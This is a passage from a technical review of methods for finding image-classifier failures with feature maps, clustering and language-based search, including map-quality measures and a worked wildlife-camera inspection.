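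Domino ranked above PlaneSpot in the user study, the reverse of their order on planted failures, where PlaneSpot led on COCO by 0.48 to 0.38. The difference in the user study was not significant, but it adds to the doubt about whether planted failures resemble natural ones. Domino may also have had an advantage in the study, because it forms its groups from CLIP features and the researchers searched with CLIP. A group that is compact in CLIP's feature space is easier to find again with CLIP.

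Descriptions that fitted more of the 20 images were hardly more likely to be correct (the correlation was 0.06). Of those that fitted at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two methods' groups.

Johnson and colleagues expected this, because these methods look for groups with many errors. Suppose a network recognises 90% of zebras with people. If a method groups the other 10%, a viewer will see only misclassified images and conclude that the network cannot recognise zebras with people. The correctly recognised zebras are missing from the group, but would be visible nearby on a map of the whole class. The participants saw only grids of images, so the study tests the groups that PlaneSpot takes from a map, but not how well people would do with the map itself.

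The students also disagreed with each other, so one person's reading of a cluster is a poor guide to what another would find in it. All three descriptions meant the same thing for only a quarter of the PlaneSpot and Domino groups, and all three were different for 30%. In one case of agreement, everyone who saw the group wrote that the network fails on broccoli on pizza.

In practice, people seldom make the check that Johnson and colleagues made. For *VibE*, Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven engineers who develop image models at a technology company. Once the engineers had a plausible cause, they usually went straight to changing the model or the data. Gathering images to support a request for new data was slow, and one engineer reported spending one to two hours picking them by hand. In response, Yuan and colleagues built the VibE tool, which shows CLIP features on a UMAP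 map and lets users search for images by describing them in words. The search ranks images by similarity to the text, whether or not the model got them right, so the results can include the correctly recognised zebras.

### Subtracting the class from the features

PlaneSpot maps one class at a time, partly because differences between classes would otherwise dominate the layout. This is impractical with 93 dog breeds and fewer than ten test images per breed. A weakness that affects all breeds, such as failure on blurred photographs, would also be spread across 93 small maps.

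Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, subtract the average feature vector of each class from its images and then cluster all classes together. If a feature vector is roughly the sum of a part for the object and a part for the setting, then for image $x$ of class $c$

$$e_x \approx o_c + s_x, \qquad \bar e_c \approx o_c + \bar s_c, \qquad e_x - \bar e_c \approx s_x - \bar s_c$$

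where $\bar e_c$ is the class average and $\bar s_c$ the average setting of that class. The object cancels out. What remains is the setting relative to what is usual for the class. If most huskies in a collection stand in snow, a husky in snow ends up near zero, while a chihuahua in snow keeps a large difference, so the two may not end up in the same cluster. The method works best when every class appears in many settings.

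On 887 test photographs of dogs, with features from a recent CLIP model, the subtraction mixed the breeds as intended. Their silhouette score fell from 0.64 to -0.13. Alblas and colleagues then reduced the vectors to ten dimensions with UMAP and clustered them with HDBSCAN, which leaves isolated points unassigned. A language model described each cluster from a collage of ten images. They used a two-dimensional map only to inspect the result. The nine clusters included puppies, dogs in snow, dogs on furniture and dogs at shows.

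The classifier under test was right on 90% of all the photographs. Its accuracy was between 86% and 96% on eight of the nine clusters, but only 71% on the other, which the language model described as cluttered, blurred and of low resolution. That cluster has just 14 images, so the classifier made four errors on it. A random set of 14 photographs would contain four or more errors about 4% of the time, and one such result among nine clusters is weak evidence that the classifier does worse on images of this kind.

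More than half of the photographs (53%) belonged to no cluster. The classifier was right on 91% of them, which leaves about 42 errors, roughly half of all the errors in the test, that the clusters cannot explain.

In a second test, the researchers caused much stronger failures by damaging every test photograph with artificial snow, rain, motion blur, black bars or a blacked-out area, which cut accuracy to 38%. The method now found three clusters that largely followed the type of damage. Snow and rain shared one cluster, blur and the blacked-out area shared another, and most photographs with black bars formed the third. Even mildly damaged photographs were usually placed in the cluster for their type of damage.

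On military vehicles, the clusters largely followed the three videos from which the researchers had cut the 289 images. The classifier did worst, with 44% accuracy, on a cluster that came almost entirely from one low-quality video, but the language model's description did not mention the poor quality. The vehicle clusters were tighter than the dog clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.83 compared with 0.67, but less informative. Alblas and colleagues suggest subtracting the average of each video instead.

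### Methods that start from words

Recent methods go further and use named properties to find the failures as well as to describe them. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, work with concept bottleneck models. Such a network first predicts a fixed list of concepts, such as "lake" or "medium size", and then derives the class from those predictions alone. For each misclassified image, CB-SLICE computes how much the class prediction would change if concept $i$ were switched off or on:

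$$T_i = (1 - \hat c_i)\, D_{KL}(\hat y_{c_i = 0} \,\|\, \hat y) + \hat c_i\, D_{KL}(\hat y_{c_i = 1} \,\|\, \hat y)$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability of the concept, $\hat y$ is the vector of predicted class probabilities, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The method keeps the concepts with the highest average scores for each class and clusters the errors by the network's outputs for those concepts, without using a map.

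Konforti and colleagues tested it on collections with known failures. Waterbirds pairs birds with the wrong habitat, and MetaShift contains cats outdoors and dogs indoors. In CelebA the task was to tell male from female faces, and in MNIST-Sum to add two digits. For each known failure, they took the returned group that matched it best. Their main score, Precision@10, is the share of that group's ten most typical images that belong to the known failure. GEORGE clusters a two-dimensional projection of the network's features. HiBug2 has a language model tag the images, then searches for combinations of tags with many errors.

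| Collection | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| MetaShift | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

These scores are for networks that learned the concepts before the classes. GEORGE, the method in the table most similar to PlaneSpot, did as well as CB-SLICE on MetaShift but far worse on the other datasets. The comparison did not include PlaneSpot, whose confidence coordinate might have helped.

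CB-SLICE can explain errors in more detail than a map. In one Waterbirds cluster, the network had mistaken land birds in front of lakes for water birds. It had also wrongly predicted "medium size" for them, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the collection are water birds. The lake and the size error together explain the mistakes better than the lake alone, since the network classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. Someone looking at a map would probably attribute the mistakes only to the lake.

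CB-SLICE requires a list of concepts chosen in advance and a network trained to use them. In these tests, the list included the properties behind the known failures, such as the background of each bird. CB-SLICE could not have named backgrounds if they had not been on the list.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, let a language model write the list. Their method looks for failures in object detection, where a network has to find and outline things in a scene. From a description of the task, the language model proposes conditions that might cause trouble, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". It proposes more from captions of sample images. A vision-language model then receives each condition $h$ with each image region $u$, and the method turns the model's scores $z$ for the answers "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

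$$c^{(h)}(u) = \frac{\exp(z_{\text{yes}})}{\exp(z_{\text{yes}}) + \exp(z_{\text{no}})}$$

GH-ESD keeps a condition only if errors become more frequent as this number rises. Because the regions include correct detections, the test guards against the mistake Johnson and colleagues describe, in which a description fits the successes as well as the errors. The test kept "dumpsters that resemble trucks" and rejected "very distant cars". The method uses the steepest slope in any stretch of the data, which makes chance findings more likely. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a correction for multiple tests, and the results were about as good.

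For the evaluation, three researchers defined 21 kinds of detection failure in a collection of about 12,000 images, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking them. GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. Its 102 conditions covered 90% of the failures the researchers had defined, and 74% of the conditions matched one of those failures. When GH-ESD used only the conditions from general knowledge, Precision@10 was 0.62, and with only those from captions it was 0.21. Before the test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer everywhere outside the 21 failures, which removed the miscellaneous errors that would be present in a real search.

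Scores from different papers are hard to compare. On Waterbirds, Domino scored a Precision@10 of 1.00 in Zhang and colleagues' tests but between 0.53 and 0.72 in Konforti and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different networks and validation images, and Konforti and colleagues deliberately made mismatched birds and backgrounds rare in their validation set.

### Is the map still needed?

A two-dimensional map is no longer necessary for automatic search. CB-SLICE and GH-ESD do not use one, and both produce testable descriptions, whereas PlaneSpot leaves the viewer to write them. When a failure is easy to put into words and a language model is likely to suggest it, starting from words is probably better.

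A map is more useful for failures that the automatic search overlooks. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) clusters a detector's errors in ten dimensions, uses language models to explain each cluster, and shows the errors on a separate two-dimensional UMAP map. An engineer testing a person detector noticed a dense patch on the map that the clustering had not returned. It contained people with horses, and the language model's explanation was that the horses' heads and legs were hiding people or being mistaken for them. Only 32% of detections in this group were correct, compared with 61% overall.

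That gap is probably too large. VISLIX builds a group from errors and adds only correct detections that lie very close to them, so it may leave out many people whom the detector found beside horses. The group still appears to have been useful. When Yan and colleagues trained the detector further on images resembling eight groups that engineers had saved, including this one, the detector's average precision rose from 0.754 to about 0.79. Further training on the original images lowered it to 0.727.

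The language model's explanations were sometimes wrong. For one group of a dog detector's errors, VISLIX reported that the detector mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues looked at the images and concluded that more likely the detector had found only part of each dog, or towels and pillows had covered some of it. The explanations of single images were mostly sound, and the error seems to have arisen when the language model summarised them.

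Zhang and colleagues also expect people to remain involved, because a language model's list of possible failures may be incomplete and a collection may contain too few examples of a failure for any statistical test. It is less clear how much of that work needs a map. Plumb and colleagues noted that nobody had systematically compared interactive maps with automatic clustering. The engineers who tried VISLIX had the map, the clusters and the text search together, so the study does not show how much each contributed.

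## How to test a pattern seen on a map

A cluster on a map can come from the image collection, the encoder's features, the neighbor affinities that the mapping method computes, or the final layout alone. No single check covers all four, so an inspector usually needs several and may as well start with the easiest.

Looking at the images in a cluster takes minutes and can immediately reveal duplicates, watermarks or wrong labels, though it can't reveal a group that the map failed to separate. Almost any twenty photographs have something in common, so it is easy to read too much into a shared property. It helps to look at an equal number of images of the same class from elsewhere on the map, because a property that both sets share can't explain the cluster.

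### Trustworthiness and continuity

A map can get an image's neighbors wrong in two ways. A false neighbor is close on the map but not in feature space, and a lost neighbor is close in feature space but not on the map. Kaski, Nikkilä and colleagues (2003), in *Trustworthiness and metrics in visualizing similarity of gene expression*, proposed a score for each. Trustworthiness falls with false neighbors, and continuity falls with lost ones:

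$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in U_k(i)} \big(r(i,j) - k\big)$$

$$C(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in V_k(i)} \big(\hat r(i,j) - k\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of images and $k$ the number of neighbors considered. $U_k(i)$ contains the false neighbors of image $i$, and $r(i,j)$ is the rank of $j$ by distance from $i$ in feature space. $V_k(i)$ contains the lost neighbors, and $\hat r(i,j)$ is the rank of $j$ by distance from $i$ on the map. The factor in front scales both scores to between 0 and 1.

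In one example, six images have feature vectors that lie along a line, and $k = 2$. The map leaves five images in place and moves image C next to the wrong group.

| Image | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in feature space | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Position on the map | 0 | 1 | 8.5 | 10 | 11 | 13 |

In feature space, the two nearest neighbors of C are B and A. On the map they are D and E, which rank third and fourth in feature space, so these false neighbors add (3 − 2) + (4 − 2) = 3 to the penalty. C is also a false neighbor of D on the map. It ranks third among D's neighbors in feature space, which adds another 1. The total penalty of 4 is multiplied by 2/(6 × 2 × 5) = 1/30, so trustworthiness is 1 − 4/30, or about 0.87.

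C has lost its neighbors B and A, which now rank fourth and fifth on the map and add 2 + 3 = 5 to the penalty. D has lost F, which now ranks third and adds 1. Continuity is therefore 1 − 6/30 = 0.80.

Both scores can also be computed for one image at a time. *Channel Charting* (2018), which applies them to radio signals, defines a map's trustworthiness as the average of its points' trustworthiness. In the example, C has a trustworthiness of 0.4, D has 0.8 and the other four have 1, so the average is again 0.87.

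One badly placed image visibly lowers the average trustworthiness of a map of six images, but not of a map of a large collection. An image with random neighbors on the map scores about 0.5. If 300 images in a collection of 60,000 had random neighbors and the rest scored 0.97, the average would be 0.968, so someone inspecting those 300 images couldn't tell from the average that they were badly placed.

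The scores also penalize errors only lightly when $n$ is large, because they measure each error relative to the size of the collection. Suppose $k$ is 10 and every image's ten map neighbors rank around 600th in feature space. None of them is a true neighbor, yet with 60,000 images the trustworthiness is still 0.99. The share of true neighbors that the map keeps, which is zero in this example, is stricter and easier to interpret.

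Colouring each point by its own score shows where the errors are. Kaski and colleagues instead removed the least trustworthy points from their final display, but this would be a poor choice for anyone looking for odd images. They also suggest listing the pairs that lower continuity most. If many of these pairs join the same two clusters, the clusters are close in feature space and the gap between them on the map is doubtful.

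Kaski and colleagues put trustworthiness first because, they argue, false neighbors mislead the viewer, while lost neighbors only mean a missed discovery. But a missed discovery can be just as serious for someone searching a collection for artefacts or failures. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) describes steadiness and cohesiveness as a similar pair of scores. These apply the same distinction to whole clusters.

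Neither trustworthiness nor continuity can detect an exaggerated gap, because both use only ranks. In the example, C has moved far away from A and B, but A and B still have perfect scores because C is still the second closest image to each. The impostor datasets described earlier also keep every rank, so they would get the same scores as the real data.

### High scores on misleading maps

Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, tested how bad a map can get while its scores stay high. They trained a network to alter an existing map to raise a chosen score, using six datasets and four mapping methods. Many of the altered maps looked useless, with most points piled up at the edges. The table gives results for MNIST when trustworthiness was the target. Neighborhood hit is the share of an image's map neighbors that have its label, and distance consistency is the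 share of images that lie closer to the centre of their own class than to the centre of any other class.

| Score | t-SNE | t-SNE, altered | Isomap | Isomap, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.951 | 0.935 | 0.763 | 0.910 |
| Continuity | 0.934 | 0.903 | 0.919 | 0.870 |
| True neighbors kept | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.151 | 0.292 |
| Neighborhood hit | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.419 | 0.609 |
| Distance consistency | 0.804 | 0.515 | 0.494 | 0.272 |

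Altering the t-SNE map hardly changed its trustworthiness but sharply reduced its distance consistency. Altering the Isomap map raised its trustworthiness and nearly doubled the share of true neighbors, so the altered map did represent neighbors more accurately. But its large shapes were arbitrary, and viewers notice shapes before neighbors. When the researchers spread the points out again with a standard graph-drawing method, some maps showed rings and dumbbells that do not exist in the data.

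Machado and colleagues conclude that a high score is not enough to trust a map, although a low score is a good reason to reject one. They recommend combining scores that tend to vary independently, including trustworthiness, continuity, true neighbors, neighborhood hit and distance consistency. They think ordinary use is unlikely to produce a map as misleading as theirs, though it could.

### Finding the step at which a cluster was lost

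The scores above do not explain why a map splits a class or fails to show it as a group. t-SNE and UMAP first compute affinities, which amount to a graph of linked neighbors, and then lay out the graph. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, examine the graph before the layout. A layout can't be expected to group a class whose members are poorly linked to each other in the graph. If the members are well linked and the map still splits the class, the layout caused the split.

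Their two measures need a label for every image. Write $N_i$ for the images linked to image $i$, $S_i$ for those among them with the same label, and $p_{ij}$ for the strength of a link. Precision is the share of link strength that stays within the class:

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in S_i} p_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in N_i} p_{ij}}$$

An image with links of 0.9 and 0.6 to its own class and one of 0.5 to another class has a precision of 1.5/2.0 = 0.75. Recall measures whether the class holds together:

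$$R_i = \frac{|S_i|}{|S_i| + |M_i|}$$

In its lenient form, $M_i$ contains the images of the class that cannot be reached from $i$ by following links within the class. In its strict form, it contains every image of the class that has no direct link to $i$. A setting between 0 and 1 mixes the two forms.

A lenient recall of 1 means the class is in one piece, but low values are harder to interpret. If an image has 15 links within its class and cannot reach 100 other images in that class, its recall is 15/115, or 0.13, whether the class has 200 images or 5,000. Large classes can therefore score close to zero after a fairly minor break.

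Van der Hoorn and colleagues applied this test to 19,029 nerve fibers from a brain scan, each described by 40 numbers and labelled with one of eight bundles. On a UMAP map made with default settings, one bundle was split in two by another. The divided bundle had very high recall, so its fibers were connected in the graph, and it appeared whole in a second run with the same settings. The split was therefore an artefact of the layout. The two bundles really were close, though, because links between them lowered the precision of some fibers in the divided bundle.

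A large bundle appeared in several pieces on both maps, and its recall was close to zero. The links were already missing before the layout, so rerunning UMAP would not have helped. The researchers concluded that 15 neighbors were probably too few.

t-SNE's default perplexity of 30 also broke the bundles into fragments. A search for the best balance of precision and recall between 2 and 1,000 gave a perplexity of 606. The large bundle on its own needed about 1,331, and at 4,609 several other bundles moved close to it and to each other. No single setting suited all eight.

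If an analyst chooses the perplexity that best reproduces the labels, the map is no longer independent evidence that the labels correspond to clusters. The researchers advise against tuning the graph to fit clusters found in the same data.

If an unexpected cluster contains unlabelled images, someone first has to open and tag them. The method does not work with t-SimCNE, which has no neighbor graph. It could be quite useful with parametric UMAP, which uses the same graph as ordinary UMAP. If precision and recall are high but the map mixes two classes, the likely cause is the projector or its training.

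### Rerunning the map

Comparing two runs exposed the false split in the fiber bundle. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) extend this idea to as many as 1,000 runs in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*. They made UMAP maps of 31 datasets with default settings, aligned the runs of each dataset as closely as possible, and placed every point at its median position across runs. Some datasets' maps varied much more from run to run than others'. For one artificial set of circles, even the number of visible clusters changed, but the median map recovered the clusters present in the data.

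An image's median position hides how much its position varies between runs. If an image falls in one cluster in 60% of runs and in another in the other 40%, the median puts it in or near the first. The researchers therefore colour each point by how far it moves between runs. They also tried ellipses around the points, lines that trace their movement, density plots, and a row of maps from the most typical to the most unusual. They have not yet tested which of these displays helps people most.

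Their other main finding is that a pattern can appear in repeated UMAP runs and still be false. They sampled points from a single bell-shaped cloud in three dimensions, which has no clusters. The median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to a single run, and both showed dense and sparse regions that meant nothing. All the runs used the same sample, so they reproduced the same chance clumps. Comparing several of these maps would therefore have made someone more confident in a false pattern.

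Changing the data slightly before each run tests whether a pattern on the map is real. Nylund and colleagues either added random noise or left out part of the data. Noise of 1% or 5% of the data's standard deviation reduced false structure and hardly affected the usual quality scores. Larger amounts weakened local structure but often improved the broad arrangement. For photographs, leaving images out is simpler, because noise added to a feature vector may not match any change a camera could produce.

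Rerunning the map with new seeds can reveal patterns that arise by chance in the layout, and rerunning it with altered data can reveal those that arise by chance in the sample, but neither can reveal a bias that every run shares. For example, if the encoder groups photographs by their watermark, the watermark cluster will still appear when the seed changes or the data are subsampled.

### Scoring maps on held-out data

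Chang and colleagues also use MEDAL, the autoencoder method described earlier for detecting unfamiliar inputs, to choose between maps. They train an autoencoder of the same design on each candidate map, then pick the map from which the decoder rebuilds held-out inputs with the smallest error.

On MNIST, MEDAL favoured UMAP with 35 neighbours. With six, the map misplaced some held-out digits, and with 186 it squeezed several digits together. For t-SNE, MEDAL selected a perplexity of 53 on the mouse brain cells and 499 on about 25,000 cells from *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal. Three earlier diagnostics, which score a map only on the data used to make it, often selected a value at the edge of the range on the *Hydra* data. MEDAL was also faster, taking 43 minutes for the full search, while the others took 63 to 351.

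Because it uses held-out data, this method tests whether a map generalises. But a small error does not show that the visible clusters are real. If a map splits one class into two clusters, a flexible decoder can learn to rebuild the class from both, and the error may hardly rise. Squared error also gives most weight to whatever varies most in the input, so a map can score well while losing a subtle but important subclass. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that MEDAL inherits the failures of the map it copies, and they recommend using it alongside other measures.

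### Good practice, and what is still unsettled

De Bodt and colleagues list twenty recommendations for making and using maps, several of them about exploring data. They suggest using more than one method and varying the settings that have a clear meaning, such as the number of neighbours, while leaving the technical ones at their defaults. Strange shapes deserve investigation because they often reveal mistakes. For instance, a long thin streak can appear when someone has left the sample numbers in the data as a feature. Colouring the points by information that the method did not use, such as the place and date of collection, can expose differences between batches.

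Other recommendations help readers avoid false impressions. Plotting points in random order keeps one group from covering another, which addresses the problem of hidden digits that Chari and Pachter noticed. t-SNE and UMAP plots should have no tick marks or axis labels, and both axes should have the same scale. De Bodt and colleagues also ask researchers to report the software version and settings, to state which later analyses were prompted by a map, and, if the map is important to the argument, to give the share of neighbors it preserves.

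The two most important recommendations for testing a pattern are to run calculations such as clustering or classification on the higher-dimensional data, and to check any hypothesis drawn from a map with an independent test.

The review leaves some questions open. Quality scores can rank maps, but the best possible score for a dataset is usually unknown, so it is often impossible to say whether a map is good enough. Topological methods can check whether a loop on a map exists in the original data, and its authors call for a comparable way to verify clusters. They also want more work on clustering in five to ten UMAP dimensions, a compromise that both the dog-photograph study and VISLIX used. The few existing user studies suggest that people treat the methods as black boxes and prefer eye-catching maps.

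### A worked inspection

Suppose a wildlife project has 80,000 photographs from automatic cameras and a classifier that names the animal in each. Before making a map, an analyst sets half of the photographs aside. The cameras shoot in bursts, so she keeps each burst within one half to avoid having near-duplicates in both. She then runs t-SNE on the classifier's features for the other 40,000 and notices a tight, isolated cluster of 240 fox photographs.

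She opens 60 random images from the island and 60 fox images from elsewhere. Grass and tree trunks are common in both sets, so they can't explain the island. Of the island images, 54 are grey infrared shots taken at night, compared with 12 of the others. About half of the island images come from a single camera, which is a second possible explanation.

Next she finds the 15 nearest neighbors of each island image in the full feature space. On average, 11 of them are also in the island. The island holds only 0.6% of the images, so the average by chance would be 0.09. The group therefore exists in the full feature space, not just on the map. But the distance from an island image to the nearest fox outside the island is typically only 15% greater than to the nearest one inside, so the wide gap on the map exaggerates the separation. She also looks for images outside the island that have most of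 their neighbors inside it, and finds 35 more infrared foxes scattered elsewhere on the map.

She makes ten more maps with different seeds, leaving out a random tenth of the images each time. The island's position changes, but it stays together in nine maps and splits in one. The infrared photographs also form a group on a map of DINOv2 features, with foxes, badgers and deer mixed together. Being infrared is evidently a prominent property of the photographs and not peculiar to one network's features. The finding about the classifier could still have been right if there had been no such group on the DINOv2 map, because the classifier's behaviour depends on its own features.

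She knows that the classifier represents infrared foxes differently, but not whether it makes more mistakes on them. Before opening the reserved half, she writes down the hypothesis that, among foxes photographed by the same cameras, the classifier is right less often in infrared than in colour. Comparing only photographs from the same cameras addresses the second explanation.

A colleague who cannot see the classifier's answers picks 200 infrared and 200 colour photographs of foxes from the reserved half, one per burst. Each camera supplies as many infrared photographs as colour ones. The classifier correctly names 142 of the infrared foxes (71%) and 180 of the colour ones (90%). The difference is 19 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 27. With 40 photographs of each kind, as in the test of underwater tench, the same percentages would have given an interval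 of about 2 to 36.

She tested only this hypothesis. If she had tested twenty, one for each odd-looking island, she would have needed a stricter threshold, because about one would have passed at the usual 5% level by chance.

The result supports her hypothesis but does not identify the cause, because night photographs differ from daytime ones in more than colour. She can convert the 200 colour photographs to grey and run the classifier again. If its accuracy stays near 90%, missing colour is not the main problem, and she should look next at blur and at glare from the infrared flash.
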